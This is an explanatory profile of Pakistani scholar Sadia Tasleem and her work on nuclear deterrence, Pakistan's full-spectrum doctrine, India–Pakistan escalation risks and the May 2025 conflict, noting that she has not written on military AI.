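# Sadia Tasleem on nuclear deterrence, new technology and strategic stability in South Asia

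## Who is Sadia Tasleem, and what has she written about AI?

Sadia Tasleem is a Pakistani scholar of nuclear strategy who teaches at Quaid-i-Azam University in Islamabad. She writes about nuclear deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation), and especially about how Pakistan's officers, officials and analysts think about it. She is critical of their thinking, and believes that Pakistan has come to treat nuclear weapons as an answer to nearly every threat, with too little discussion of the dangers the weapons themselves bring.

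She has no known publication, talk or interview on artificial intelligence. Her work describes how deterrence between India and Pakistan operates and where it fails, and readers can compare this with what others have written about military AI.

### The rivalry and its vocabulary

India and Pakistan have been rivals since British rule ended in 1947, and most of their wars have been over Kashmir, which both claim. Pakistan began enriching uranium for a weapon in the mid-1970s, according to *Pakistan Nuclear Overview*, a country profile by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own shortly afterwards. Pakistan has joined neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the treaty banning nuclear tests.

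India and Pakistan have fought since the tests. In February 2019, after a suicide bombing by a militant group based in Pakistan, Indian aircraft dropped bombs near the Pakistani town of Balakot. Pakistani aircraft then shot down an Indian jet, and Pakistan captured the pilot and returned him within days. In May 2025, after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at several Pakistani military facilities, and the two sides exchanged fire for some days. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) call this the two countries' most significant armed conflict in decades and add that some of the air and missile bases India struck probably have nuclear missions.

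India is much larger than Pakistan and has stronger conventional (non-nuclear) forces. Pakistan sees that gap as growing and relies heavily on nuclear weapons to make up for it, as Tasleem (2015) explains in *Creating a Constituency for Unilateral Nuclear Restraint in Pakistan*. Pakistan is particularly worried about Cold Start, the common name for an Indian army plan for rapid, limited attacks that stop short of provoking a nuclear reply. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) calls the plan "alleged", but Pakistan's planners treat it as less doubtful. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who now advises the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said in 2015 that he understood it to involve eight or nine brigades (roughly 32,000 to 36,000 troops) attacking at once within two to four days.

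Pakistan responded with Nasr, a missile that serves as a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a short-range one for battlefield use, and with a new policy. In the early 2000s it had described its strategy as "minimum credible deterrence", aimed at threats to the country's existence. Tasleem and Dalton (2019) recount in *Nuclear Emulation* that in 2013 Pakistan announced full-spectrum deterrence, the policy of using nuclear weapons of different ranges to deter attacks at every level, including limited conventional ones. Kidwai has since put the range of the arsenal at "from zero meters to 2750 kilometers", which covers all of India. Officials later combined the two names as "Full Spectrum Minimum Credible Deterrence", which Tasleem calls an oxymoron.

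The policy depends on a willingness to use nuclear weapons first. No first use is a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless attacked with them. India makes that promise with conditions, mainly that it could also respond with nuclear weapons to a chemical or biological attack. The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads deploys some for first time* (2026) reported that India still held to no first use in June 2026. Pakistan refuses to make this promise. Its leaders left the matter vague for years, but Kidwai told a seminar in Islamabad in May 2024 that Pakistan has no such policy, then repeated it for emphasis.

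Several other terms in this debate come from the Cold War. Counterforce targeting aims at an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, while countervalue targeting aims at its cities and economy. Counterforce worries a state with a small arsenal more, because it threatens the state's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Ballistic missile defence, a system for detecting and shooting down incoming ballistic missiles, adds to the worry because it might shoot down the few missiles that survive the attack and are fired in retaliation. Strategic stability exists when nuclear-armed rivals are confident that nobody can undermine their deterrents in this way, so that none gains by striking first.

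Whether that last idea fits South Asia is disputed. Topychkanov (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, thinks it may apply in its narrow sense, where neither side has a reason to strike first or expects the other to. He also reports an Indian objection to the regional frame. Pakistan's doctrine is about India, but India also has to deter China, so a two-country model describes Pakistan's position better than India's.

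Escalation control means the measures that keep a crisis or war from growing and help to end it. Flexible response was NATO's Cold War strategy of answering an attack in graduated steps, including first use of tactical nuclear weapons, against Soviet forces that NATO expected to outnumber its own. Pakistan's situation resembles NATO's, and much of Tasleem's work is about how far that resemblance goes.

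### How many warheads

Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 India had about 190 nuclear warheads, up from 180 a year earlier, and Pakistan had about 170, unchanged since 2023. The bigger change is that SIPRI now counts 12 Indian warheads as deployed, the first time it has counted any. Analysts had long assumed that India kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda think the 12 may be aboard a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. Pakistan has aircraft and land-based missiles for its warheads but is still testing its sea-based missiles. A former director of its National Defence Complex said in 2013 that Pakistan stores each warhead in three or four parts, each in a different place, and assembles it only at the last moment.

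All these numbers are uncertain, especially Pakistan's. Its government has never disclosed the size of the arsenal, so outsiders work from satellite images, missile tests and estimates of fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium used in bombs. By one estimate, Pakistan held about 5,300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium and 580 kilograms of plutonium at the start of 2024, in theory enough for more than 300 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate far fewer warheads because Pakistan probably keeps some material in reserve and lacks the launchers for several hundred weapons. They think the stockpile could reach about 200 by the late 2020s. Such forecasts have been wrong before. In 1999, the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected Pakistan to have 60 to 80 warheads by 2020.

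### Career

Tasleem's early posts were in Islamabad. *Sadia Tasleem*, an author profile on South Asian Voices, a website about the region's security, lists a lectureship in international relations at the National University of Modern Languages, a research post at the International Islamic University and a spell as senior research scholar at the National Defence University. Pakistan's armed forces educate their senior officers there, so she has worked close to the institutions she criticises. An older profile, also titled *Sadia Tasleem*, on the scholar Joseph Camilleri's website, records a 2006 research award for a monograph on nuclear cooperation between India and the United States.

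The turn towards her present concerns is clearest in 2014 and 2015, when she held the Robin Copeland Memorial Fellowship for Nonproliferation. She studied how to build support in Pakistan for unilateral nuclear restraint, in which Pakistan would limit its own arsenal without waiting for India to do the same. This was an unusual proposal. Pakistani officials favour arms control in principle and point to offers they made to India before and after the 1998 tests. India dismisses those offers as point-scoring, and the officials conclude that they have no choice but to keep building.

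Tasleem disputes that conclusion in the 2015 draft paper that came out of this period. She blames what she calls a "balance of terror" mindset, in which security depends on keeping rough nuclear parity with the adversary. A country that thinks this way lets its rival decide how many weapons it needs. If the rival is richer and has wider ambitions (India, for example, also has China in mind), the smaller country enters an arms race it can't afford. She points out that the Soviet Union fell apart despite its large arsenal, and that nuclear weapons do not stop proxy wars either. At the time, the Pakistani army was fighting insurgents in the tribal areas, a nationalist movement in Balochistan and armed gangs in Karachi, and more warheads would probably not have helped against any of them.

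She complains that the decision-makers regret having no alternative to an arms race but make no effort to look for one, though she does not accuse them of wanting the race. The paper approaches the problem through questions that she thought Pakistanis had not yet asked, including how many weapons a weaker state needs to convince a stronger one that it cannot win.

In her doctoral research at the University of British Columbia, in Canada, Tasleem studies why such questions get so little hearing. Her subject is the "hegemony" of nuclear deterrence in Pakistan, which roughly means that the idea is so dominant that people stop seeing it as one option among several. She looks for the sources of that dominance in diplomatic practice and in "discursive, material, and social structures", according to *Sadia Tasleem*, a profile by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a disarmament group to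 which she belongs.

It is unclear whether she has finished her doctorate. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, described her as a PhD candidate and a member of the Quaid-i-Azam faculty on its page for *Nuclear Emulation*, which it lists as Dalton and Tasleem (2019). Her 2024 article still listed her affiliation as a graduate programme at British Columbia. The APLN profile and the Toda Peace Institute's *Sadia Tasleem* both describe her as teaching in Islamabad and working on her thesis, but neither is dated. There is no public sign of a completed thesis or a newer post.

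### Main publications

- **2006:** *Indo-US Nuclear Cooperation*, the prize-winning monograph, is about how that cooperation would shift the balance of power in South Asia.
- **June 2013:** Tasleem (2013), a short essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, discusses American attempts to deter nuclear terrorism, a policy that she says scholars in Pakistan had barely considered.
- **June 2014:** "Conceptualizing the Relationship Between Nuclear Learning and Doctrinal Thinking", a chapter in a volume edited by Feroz Hassan Khan, deals with how Pakistan's ideas about deterrence have developed.
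- **2015:** *Creating a Constituency for Unilateral Nuclear Restraint in Pakistan* is the draft paper from her fellowship years.
- **June 2016:** Tasleem (2016), in *Pakistan’s Nuclear Use Doctrine*, pieces together from official statements, interviews and weapons programmes how Pakistan might actually use its nuclear weapons.
- **2019:** *Nuclear Emulation*, written with Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment for the *Washington Quarterly*, compares Pakistan's nuclear strategy with NATO's.
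- **July 2024:** Tasleem and Ramana (2024), in *The Limits of Anti-Nuclear Critique in Pakistan*, argue that the country's opponents of the bomb have unintentionally helped to make it seem normal.
- **August 2026:** Tasleem (2026), in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*, draws lessons from the conflict of May 2025.

She has also written for South Asian Voices, including a review of *The Quetta Experience*, a book about the Pakistan Army by the retired colonel David O. Smith.

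Her interests have changed over these twenty years. Her first monograph was about the regional balance of power, a standard topic for a Pakistani strategist. By the mid-2010s she was criticizing Pakistan's own doctrine in detail, and in her thesis and the 2024 article she asks why so few Pakistanis object to the bomb.

### Artificial intelligence

These works are about nuclear policy and mention new technology only in passing. In the 2015 draft, which comes as close to the subject as any, Tasleem lists the Indian developments that had dominated Pakistani planning: the nuclear deal with the United States, India's growing forces at sea, Cold Start and missile defence. She treats the hardware on that list as something Pakistan reacts to, usually by building more of its own, and does not explain how it works. Her August 2026 article does not discuss military AI, though it was a common topic in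 her field at the time.

Tasleem has no chapter in the main collection on AI and nuclear risk in the region, which Petr Topychkanov edited for SIPRI. It was published in April 2020 with the subtitle *South Asian Perspectives*. Saima Aman Sial, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, wrote its chapter on Pakistan's military uses of AI.

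## How does she think a war between India and Pakistan could turn nuclear?

Pakistan has never published a doctrine that sets out when it would use nuclear weapons (Narejo, Khan and Khan, *Pakistan's Ambiguous Nuclear Doctrine*, 2024). Officials defend this by arguing that an enemy who knew the thresholds could plan attacks just below them.

In her 2016 paper, *Pakistan's Nuclear Use Doctrine*, Tasleem reconstructs Pakistan's unwritten doctrine and finds that it has two aims. The first is to deter an Indian attack, conventional or nuclear, and the second is to deny India a victory if deterrence fails. She thinks Pakistan's existing arsenal may be enough, partly because denying India a victory takes less than winning a war.

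### The undeclared doctrine

Pakistan's policies on first use and nuclear testing have hardly changed since 1998. It keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, and it has not tested another nuclear device, though it might if India did. Tasleem finds only one prominent dissenter on first use, President Asif Ali Zardari, who spoke in favour of a no-first-use policy in November 2008. Even supporters of the option admit that it is demanding, because a country that means to use nuclear weapons first needs good intelligence, effective early warning and forces that can act quickly.

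Pakistanis disagree more about how large and how ready the arsenal should be. Officials adopted minimum deterrence partly to avoid an arms race. But they also called it "dynamic", meaning that Pakistan's needs grow with India's forces, so the policy does little to limit the arsenal.

Readiness is a problem because Pakistan claims the right to fire first but, by most accounts, keeps its warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime. Naeem Salik once headed arms control at the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the arsenal. He wants forces at higher readiness, though short of hair-trigger alert. The diplomat Munir Akram goes further and proposes some missiles in hardened silos and one or more nuclear submarines. Tasleem thinks Akram exaggerates what India can do and ignores the dangers of deploying weapons in advance.

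The biggest change is that Pakistan has been moving from massive retaliation, the threat of an all-out nuclear strike in response to an attack, towards a graduated response with smaller options. The clearest sign is Nasr, its battlefield missile, which Tasleem argues has lowered the point at which Pakistan might use a nuclear weapon.

It also strains the command system. The National Command Authority, at the top of the state, controls all of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but a battlefield missile may be of little use unless a field commander can fire it. Ahmed (2016), in *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability*, reports that Pakistan's official position is that it will neither deploy Nasr forward nor let field commanders decide on its use. Zafar Nawaz Jaspal, a professor at Tasleem's own university, thinks they should have that authority. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired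 brigadier who also worked on arms control at the Strategic Plans Division, thinks delegation is dangerous but expects it because the military will put battlefield effectiveness ahead of central control in a war.

Tasleem expected submarines to create the same pressure. Pakistan has moved toward sea-based weapons since her paper, and in January 2017 it tested Babur-3, a sea-launched cruise missile with a range of 450 kilometres. It may also have developed land-based weapons with shorter ranges than Nasr. Das (2025) describes concern that the "zero meters" in Khalid Kidwai's account of the arsenal's range could mean nuclear land mines or very short-range projectiles. Such weapons would be even harder than Nasr to manage from Islamabad.

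### The fear of a disarming strike

Pakistani strategists worry that Pakistan could lose its nuclear arsenal before it can use it. In the scenario they describe most often, India destroys most of Pakistan's long-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft, relies on missile defence to stop the rest, and is then free to fight any conventional war it likes. Three former senior officials raised this possibility as early as 1999, and it has been a standard argument for more missiles since.

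Pakistan has also taken a step towards counterforce. In March 2015 it tested Shaheen III, a ballistic missile with a range of 2,750 kilometres. Kidwai explained that India might develop bases on the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, in the Bay of Bengal, and that Pakistan would be allowing India a second-strike capability if it could not reach them. Although Pakistan fears for its own ability to retaliate, it had built a missile to threaten India's. Tasleem thinks it is far from clear how adding such targets to the old list of cities improves deterrence, and she notes that hardly anyone in Pakistan has assessed what the missile adds.

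In her 2016 paper, she also called the argument that missile defence would embolden India, and so lead to a nuclear exchange, "entirely hypothetical". Three years later, Tasleem and Dalton wrote that Indian missile defence was still at an early stage and that Pakistan seemed to be reacting more to India's aspirations than to anything India had deployed. They had similar doubts about Cold Start because it was unclear whether the Indian army had the resources or civilian leaders' backing for it.

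The most detailed test of this view is *India's Counterforce Temptations*, a 2018/19 article by the American political scientists Clary and Narang. They show that India had become much better at finding and hitting Pakistani weapons. Between 2003 and 2018, its stockpile grew from 30–40 warheads to 130–140. The resolution of its best imaging satellite improved from 5.8 metres to 0.65 metres, enough to tell one type of missile from another. Its longest-range drones could fly 1,000 kilometres instead of 300, which put almost all of Pakistan within reach. India also began storing some missiles in sealed canisters, probably with warheads already attached, and former officers told Narang that part of the force could be ready within minutes.

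Retired Indian officials had meanwhile begun to discuss pre-emption openly. B. S. Nagal, a former commander of India's nuclear forces, wrote in 2019 that first use could be justified against an "unstable and unpredictable adversary". India has not adopted that position, and Manpreet Sethi, an Indian scholar, argues in *The Diplomat* that India's basic philosophy of deterrence has not changed.

Whatever India intends, Clary and Narang give it only a modest chance of disarming Pakistan. Aircraft alone would be a huge problem. Pakistan has eleven main flying bases and could scatter its planes to dozens of other airfields in a crisis. Two warheads for each main base and one for each of the others comes to 89, before India has aimed at a single missile launcher. Launchers move, and Pakistan can build cheap decoys. It also has underground sites that might hold dozens of launchers or none, and India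 would have to spend warheads on them to find out. If India somehow destroyed 90 percent of the long-range force, perhaps five missiles would remain, and in 2018 its defences were nowhere near able to stop five. (India's defence research agency had claimed a success rate of 99.8 percent, which Clary and Narang say "strains mathematical credulity".)

India's position has improved since then, but probably not enough to change that conclusion. The few warheads that SIPRI now counts as deployed are a real change in readiness, but if they are at sea, they suit retaliation better than a disarming strike. The bases that India hit in May 2025 were fixed targets, and truck-mounted launchers are much harder to find.

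The evidence supports Tasleem on the weapons themselves, but gives less support to her suggestion that Pakistan overreacts. Missiles and submarines take many years to build, so a country that waits for its rival to deploy a disarming capability may respond too late. Clary and Narang accept this, and argue that Pakistan has to react to the mere possibility of such a capability.

In January 2017 Pakistan tested Ababeel, a missile that carries several warheads to get past Indian defences. If it carries four, India can destroy four warheads by hitting one missile, which gives it more reason to strike early. Pakistan's submarines have a similar weakness, because most of them would be in port when a war began.

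### From a terrorist attack to Nasr

Tasleem describes three routes to nuclear use: Pakistan's conventional defences fail, one side strikes early because it fears the other is about to, or somebody loses control of a weapon. She does not say which is most likely. Pakistan's doctrine is built around the first.

If militants from Pakistan killed many people in an Indian city, India might do nothing. After gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh held back because any attack heavy enough to hurt the Pakistani army seemed to risk a nuclear reply. More recently, India has used air power. The bombing that led to the Balakot strikes killed about 40 Indian paramilitaries, as Shankar recounts in *Article Review 127* (2019), and that crisis ended after both sides carried out air strikes. The fighting of May 2025 went further but also ended without a ground invasion.

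Suppose India also sends in the army this time. Under Cold Start, as Ahmed describes it, armoured brigades would advance up to 50 kilometres and try to stay below Pakistan's nuclear thresholds. Nobody outside Pakistan knows exactly where they are. In the early 2000s Kidwai named four things that could trigger nuclear use: the loss of much of the country's territory, the destruction of much of its forces, economic strangulation and political destabilisation. Khan, who has taken part in many simulated wars, told Tasleem that even a limited Indian offensive would probably cross two of these thresholds, and perhaps three. Pakistan's leaders could think they were fighting for survival while an Indian general still believed the operation was limited.

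If Pakistan's conventional forces stop the Indian advance, its leaders do not have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If the Indians break through and Pakistan cannot push them back, Tasleem expects it to feel compelled to use one. It would need to have its Nasr missiles ready by then. Nasr's range is only 60 kilometres, so its launchers must be close to the fighting. Satellite images suggest that Pakistan keeps them in garrisons near the border, where Indian aircraft could destroy them. Pakistan's leaders might therefore have to decide earlier than they would like, before the launchers are destroyed.

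They would also have to decide what to fire at. Tasleem and Dalton list the possibilities that Indian analysts raise:

- a single explosion as a warning
- large-scale use against the advancing troops
- strikes on Indian supply lines inside Pakistan, which conventional weapons could also hit
- strikes on Indian territory, with a higher risk of escalation

Most of these would mean setting off nuclear weapons on Pakistani soil. The weapons might not stop the advance, since several Pakistani physicists have argued that a battlefield weapon would destroy only a small number of tanks. But if Pakistan didn't use them, full-spectrum deterrence would look like a bluff.

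India would then also face a bad choice, between massive retaliation and a small nuclear reply. Its doctrine threatens massive retaliation for any nuclear attack on its forces, wherever they are, but many analysts doubt that an Indian leader would kill millions of civilians because of one or two explosions on a battlefield in Pakistan. A small reply would leave Pakistan with long-range missiles that can reach Indian cities, which, according to Clary and Narang, makes a strike on those missiles tempting. Pakistan can foresee this temptation and so has a reason to launch the missiles before India destroys them, and India can foresee that too. At this point the war has moved from the first of Tasleem's routes to the second, pre-emption, and a general nuclear war could begin even if neither side wanted one.

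Much of this chain is untested. India has never launched a Cold Start offensive and, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas*, has not actively implemented the plan. Rifaat Hussain, another Pakistani scholar whom Tasleem consulted, called deliberate nuclear use "farfetched" unless South Asia's leaders were mad. He may be right about a deliberate decision in calm conditions, but the example is worrying because each decision in it could look reasonable to the people making it.

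### Accidents and loss of control

The third route is a launch without a decision by top leaders. In peacetime, keeping warheads apart from missiles makes an accidental launch very unlikely. In a war Pakistan would want to put them together, and Khan thinks commanders would then care less about safety than about being able to fire. The physicist Zia Mian, whom Tasleem cites, worries about false alarms during a crisis, when people have little time to check them. In March 2022, India launched a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. "Not much happened", Das wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that month, but he ended the headline with "this time". The two countries were not in a military crisis when the missile landed.

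Theft is a related danger. In *Transcending narrow national interests* (2013), written for a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists roundtable that also included Tasleem, Sethi counted six terrorist attacks on sensitive Pakistani military sites between 2007 and 2012. Some of the sites may have held nuclear components, and the attackers got further inside over time. In her reply, Tasleem (2013) agreed that the threat was real but objected to singling out Pakistan, because terrorists had also struck in New York, London and Norway. Her objection is fair, but it does not answer Sethi's other point, that battlefield weapons give terrorists more places to look. By 2016 Tasleem was reporting a similar worry from Pakistani critics, that giving local commanders control of Nasr missiles would make it easier for militants to seize one.

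### Why nobody plans for the end of a war

Tasleem looked for Pakistani thinking about how to stop a war once it has started and found almost none. Her evidence is limited, because official plans are secret and she relied heavily on e-mails from three experts in April 2015. Khan told her that neither country had much idea beyond bringing in other governments, especially the United States. Hussain saw no clarity on the subject but allowed that a secret plan might exist. Tughral Yamin, a retired brigadier, was much more confident, and wrote that Pakistan's leaders had practised crises in war games and knew how to control escalation. But even he mainly described how to keep deterrence intact, which is of little help after it has failed.

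She traces the gap to two beliefs. Most Pakistani strategists think deterrence will hold, as they believe it did in the Cold War and in every crisis with India since. They also assume that if it failed, the result would be all-out war, with nothing left to control. Anyone who holds both beliefs has no reason to plan for the stages in between. In a footnote she adds another explanation, that Pakistan avoids contingency planning in general and has repeatedly failed to prepare for floods and earthquakes.

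Some strategists have a more deliberate objection, fearing that if Pakistan discussed where it might stop, India would learn the limits of its resolve and push harder in a crisis. The objection has some force, because a threat to use nuclear weapons early depends on India believing that Pakistan might carry it out, and a published plan for backing down would weaken that belief. But it only justifies keeping such plans secret, and Pakistan could still make them. Pakistan could also maintain a working telephone line without revealing anything about its resolve.

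The restraints that contained earlier crises may not last either. In the wars of 1965 and 1971, India and Pakistan left each other's dams and industrial complexes alone, which some scholars read as a tacit agreement. Tasleem writes that the separation of warheads from launchers, American diplomacy and deterrence itself have helped contain crises since the nuclear tests. Deploying Nasr would end that separation, and Pakistan may no longer trust Washington as an honest broker because the United States has grown so close to India. That would leave only deterrence, which would already have failed if war had begun.

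To reduce the risk, she wants Pakistan and India to study every scenario that could set off a crisis and to plan in ways that keep the threshold for nuclear use as high as possible. She also wants nuclear weapons to play a smaller part in coercion and war-fighting, which would require Pakistani strategists to change their minds about what the weapons can do. In the 2013 roundtable, she urged scholars to test common beliefs about deterrence, including the belief that it has prevented wars between nuclear-armed rivals. She warned that this would be difficult while governments kept the archives closed.

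She then makes three proposals for the crisis itself:

- **Outside reconnaissance.** Agreements with countries that have advanced reconnaissance would let each side check what it believes about the other's forces.
- **Open channels.** India and Pakistan would make a legally binding commitment to keep talking during a severe crisis.
- **A leaders' meeting.** When fighting starts, at least two senior military and political leaders from each side would meet and work through what each country could expect to gain and lose by the end of the war.

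The open channels look the easiest to arrange, and they would help most in an incident like the 2022 missile, when one government urgently needs to tell the other that it has made a mistake. The leaders' meeting would be harder, because a prime minister who has just ordered air strikes in response to a massacre would struggle to sit down with the other side the same week. The two governments would probably have to agree to it well in advance, so that attending did not look like weakness.

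In the example above, reconnaissance could have shown Pakistan whether an Indian advance was a limited thrust or the start of something larger. But both sides would have to trust whoever supplied the images, and the United States is an awkward choice for the reason Tasleem gives. Reconnaissance would also be less useful for monitoring nuclear forces now than when she proposed it. India once had to move and assemble its weapons before it could use them, and a satellite might have seen that happening. Clary and Narang warn that with missiles sealed in canisters and ready to fire, there may be no such preparations to see.

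## Does she think nuclear weapons have made Pakistan safer?

Tasleem thinks nuclear weapons have mostly not made Pakistan safer. In her view, they have provided much less security than the country's leaders promised and have brought dangers of their own, but she does not go so far as to say that deterrence does not work. In her article of 11 August 2026 for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she objects to treating nuclear weapons as "a universal solution to security problems". She and Toby Dalton had tried to explain the origins of this habit in 2019, and the fighting of May 2025 gave her a case for judging its results.

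### Borrowing from NATO

In *Nuclear Emulation*, Tasleem and Dalton argue that Pakistan borrowed the ideas behind NATO's Cold War strategy of flexible response, but not the means to carry it out. They found no public evidence that Pakistan's programme had the readiness, early warning and surveillance that first use requires.

Flexible response also had problems that NATO never solved, and Pakistan inherited them. Western analysts argued for years about questions such as whether a battlefield nuclear weapon deters anyone while it sits in storage, who may fire it once the army deploys it, and how they would avoid killing their own troops. Many NATO policymakers never found the strategy credible. Tasleem and Dalton therefore don't recommend that Pakistan build a better copy of it, because Pakistan could not afford one and would face all the risks NATO did.

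They attribute the selective borrowing to "bounded learning", in which people rely on familiar examples and mental shortcuts instead of studying the whole record. Pakistani writers often cite the American strategist Bernard Brodie, for instance, but mostly for a single passage from 1946, in which he wrote that the military's main purpose must now be to avert wars. These writers largely ignore the later Western debate about whether tactical nuclear weapons were useful.

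The evidence comes from a survey of what Pakistani strategists write, read and teach:

| Material | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles, 1998–2017 | 890 articles in three Pakistani security journals | 97 are on nuclear topics and 31 of those on deterrence; 23 of the 31 refer to Cold War American or NATO policy |
| Newspapers, 1998–2018 | Some 15,000 articles, mainly from large English-language dailies | About 400 are opinion pieces on nuclear issues; NATO's strategy is prominent in those on deterrence |
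| Books, 1998–2017 | The nine best-known Pakistani books on nuclear weapons | Seven discuss Pakistan's choices with reference to NATO |
| Course syllabuses, 1996–2012 | 12, from three universities | Early American works by Brodie, Henry Kissinger and Thomas Schelling recur |
| Interviews | A dozen scholars and researchers in Islamabad and Rawalpindi | Most learned about deterrence from Western Cold War literature |

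This is good evidence that Pakistani strategists learned to think about deterrence from American books. It also shows that they had published little on the subject, with 31 articles in about twenty years. It is much weaker evidence that Pakistan copied its strategy from NATO, because an official who has already decided to build a battlefield missile may cite NATO afterwards as a respectable precedent. Tasleem and Dalton describe officials using NATO this way and say it is common in Islamabad's policy seminars. The count of books is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the seven are collections by critics of the bomb, who mention NATO to argue for something else.

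The case of Shireen Mazari, a scholar who became a politician, suggests another explanation. In 2002 she wrote that battlefield nuclear weapons were unsuitable for Pakistan because the country is too narrow to separate the battlefield from the areas behind it. By 2014 she supported them, citing Cold Start and Indian missile defence. She could have drawn on NATO's example in 2002 too, so India's plans probably did more to change her mind.

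A comparison with another country, such as India, would have helped. Indian strategists may well have read the same American books, yet India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and rejects the idea of fighting with them. If Indian journals cited the Cold War as often as Pakistani ones do, the 23 articles would be weak evidence of why Pakistan chose its doctrine. The most direct evidence of copying is second-hand. American participants in informal talks reported that senior Pakistani officers had privately admitted examining NATO's experience while working on their own strategy.

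Some Pakistani scholars reject or heavily qualify the comparison with NATO. Mansoor Ahmed, whom Tasleem and Dalton quote, accepts that Pakistan seems to be following NATO in developing tactical weapons. But he sees no evidence that it plans the precise counterforce strikes central to NATO's strategy, or that it has deployed the weapons or reorganised its army to fight a nuclear war. Tughral Yamin objects that Pakistan lacks strategic depth, meaning room to retreat, and so cannot accept losing any territory. He regards short-range nuclear weapons as just one more way of strengthening deterrence.

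Ahmed's facts fit the claim that Pakistan adopted the concepts without the operations. Tasleem and Dalton add that a country's forces can lag behind its ideas. Americans were discussing launch on warning (firing before the enemy's missiles land) in 1958 but did not have what it required until 1979. That is a fair reply, but it makes their argument hard to disprove, because deploying Nasr would count as following NATO, while not deploying it may only mean that Pakistan's forces have yet to catch up.

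### Why alternatives get so little attention

Tasleem and Dalton conclude that nuclear deterrence in Pakistan has become "a solution in search of a problem". A government would normally identify a threat and then ask what might deter it, but they think Pakistani strategists start from nuclear deterrence and treat every Indian advance as a reason for more of it. They expected Pakistan to keep acquiring nuclear weapons as a result.

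A 2019 review on South Asian Voices accepted that Pakistan had emulated NATO but found the argument about the growth of the arsenal "not fully developed". The criticism is reasonable, because fear of India could explain a growing arsenal without NATO's example, and SIPRI's estimate of Pakistan's warheads has not risen since 2023.

Tasleem had been working towards this argument for some years. Dawn's *We are adding to our nuclear arsenal* (2015) reports a talk she gave at the University of Karachi in January 2015. She said Pakistani universities taught a few American theorists so heavily that scientists and policymakers could no longer imagine another kind of deterrence. She named Kenneth Waltz, who argued that the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more stable, and Herman Kahn, who wrote about how a nuclear war might be fought.

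She also had practical reasons for calling the arsenal dangerous. She worried about its cost, the growing difficulty of managing it and its vulnerability to cyber attack. She preferred to call the rivalry with India "nuclear competition" rather than an arms race, because the two countries are too unequal to match each other weapon for weapon. She thought the technology itself and the scientists' own stake in the programme were helping to drive it.

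In that talk she presented China as a better model. During the Cold War China faced threats from both the Soviet Union and the United States but kept a modest arsenal because, in her view, it understood that deterrence works mainly on the enemy's mind. Four years later she and Dalton found that Pakistani writers rarely discussed Chinese ideas about deterrence, although China had long cooperated with Pakistan on nuclear technology. Their explanation was that many Pakistani strategists had studied in the West and read English more easily than Chinese.

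China's example applies only partly to Pakistan, because China could have lost a great deal of territory to an invader and survived, while Pakistan's main cities and roads lie close to the Indian border. The South Asian Voices reviewer still thought Pakistan could adopt parts of the Chinese approach, beginning with a conditional promise of no first use and more conventional missiles.

Her doctoral thesis, on the "hegemony" of nuclear deterrence in Pakistan, extends the question beyond university teaching. If belief in deterrence rests on diplomacy and social structures as well as on reading lists, assigning different books will not be enough to change it. Her 2024 article with the physicist M. V. Ramana comes closest to a published version of this argument. It considers why Pakistan has had so little opposition to the bomb since a brief period after the 1998 tests.

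Tasleem and Ramana put part of the blame on the opponents, who for 25 years have mostly argued about safety, command and control, arms races and the weaknesses of short-range missiles. Such arguments can imply that better-managed weapons would be acceptable. Warnings about the horrors of nuclear war don't persuade many Pakistanis, because they see the bomb as preventing such a war. Tasleem and Ramana want opponents to write instead about how nuclear weapons affect everyday social and political life. By that standard, much of Tasleem's own work on Nasr and escalation has the same fault.

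Atta Ullah, a research assistant at a think tank in Quetta, replied that the bomb has been worth its cost because it prevents ruinous wars. He compares Pakistan with Ukraine, where an estimate from December 2023 put the cost of reconstruction at about $486 billion. He thinks Pakistan, whose whole economy was worth about $345 billion in 2024, has spent only a fraction of the Ukrainian sum on its arsenal. The comparison is useful, but it assumes that Pakistan would have suffered such a war without nuclear weapons, which is what he needs to prove.

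### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, an attack at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir killed 26 people. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India also suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement on sharing the rivers that both countries depend on. On 7 May it struck what it described as terrorist infrastructure in Pakistan. Pakistan said the sites were civilian and included mosques.

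Pakistan's air force then shot down several Indian aircraft. *Marka-e-Haq* (Khan, Mir and Abbas, 2026), a report from the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, gives a Pakistani count of six or seven. India followed with drones and with missile strikes on air bases and other military sites, and on 10 May Pakistan launched a large conventional counterattack. A ceasefire followed the same day, helped by a good deal of American diplomacy. The fighting killed almost 70 people, according to *Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026), a paper for the French think tank Ifri.

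Tasleem thinks the conflict showed that full-spectrum deterrence was a "huge but false" promise. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the crisis, and fear of escalation did not stop India from striking deep inside Pakistan.

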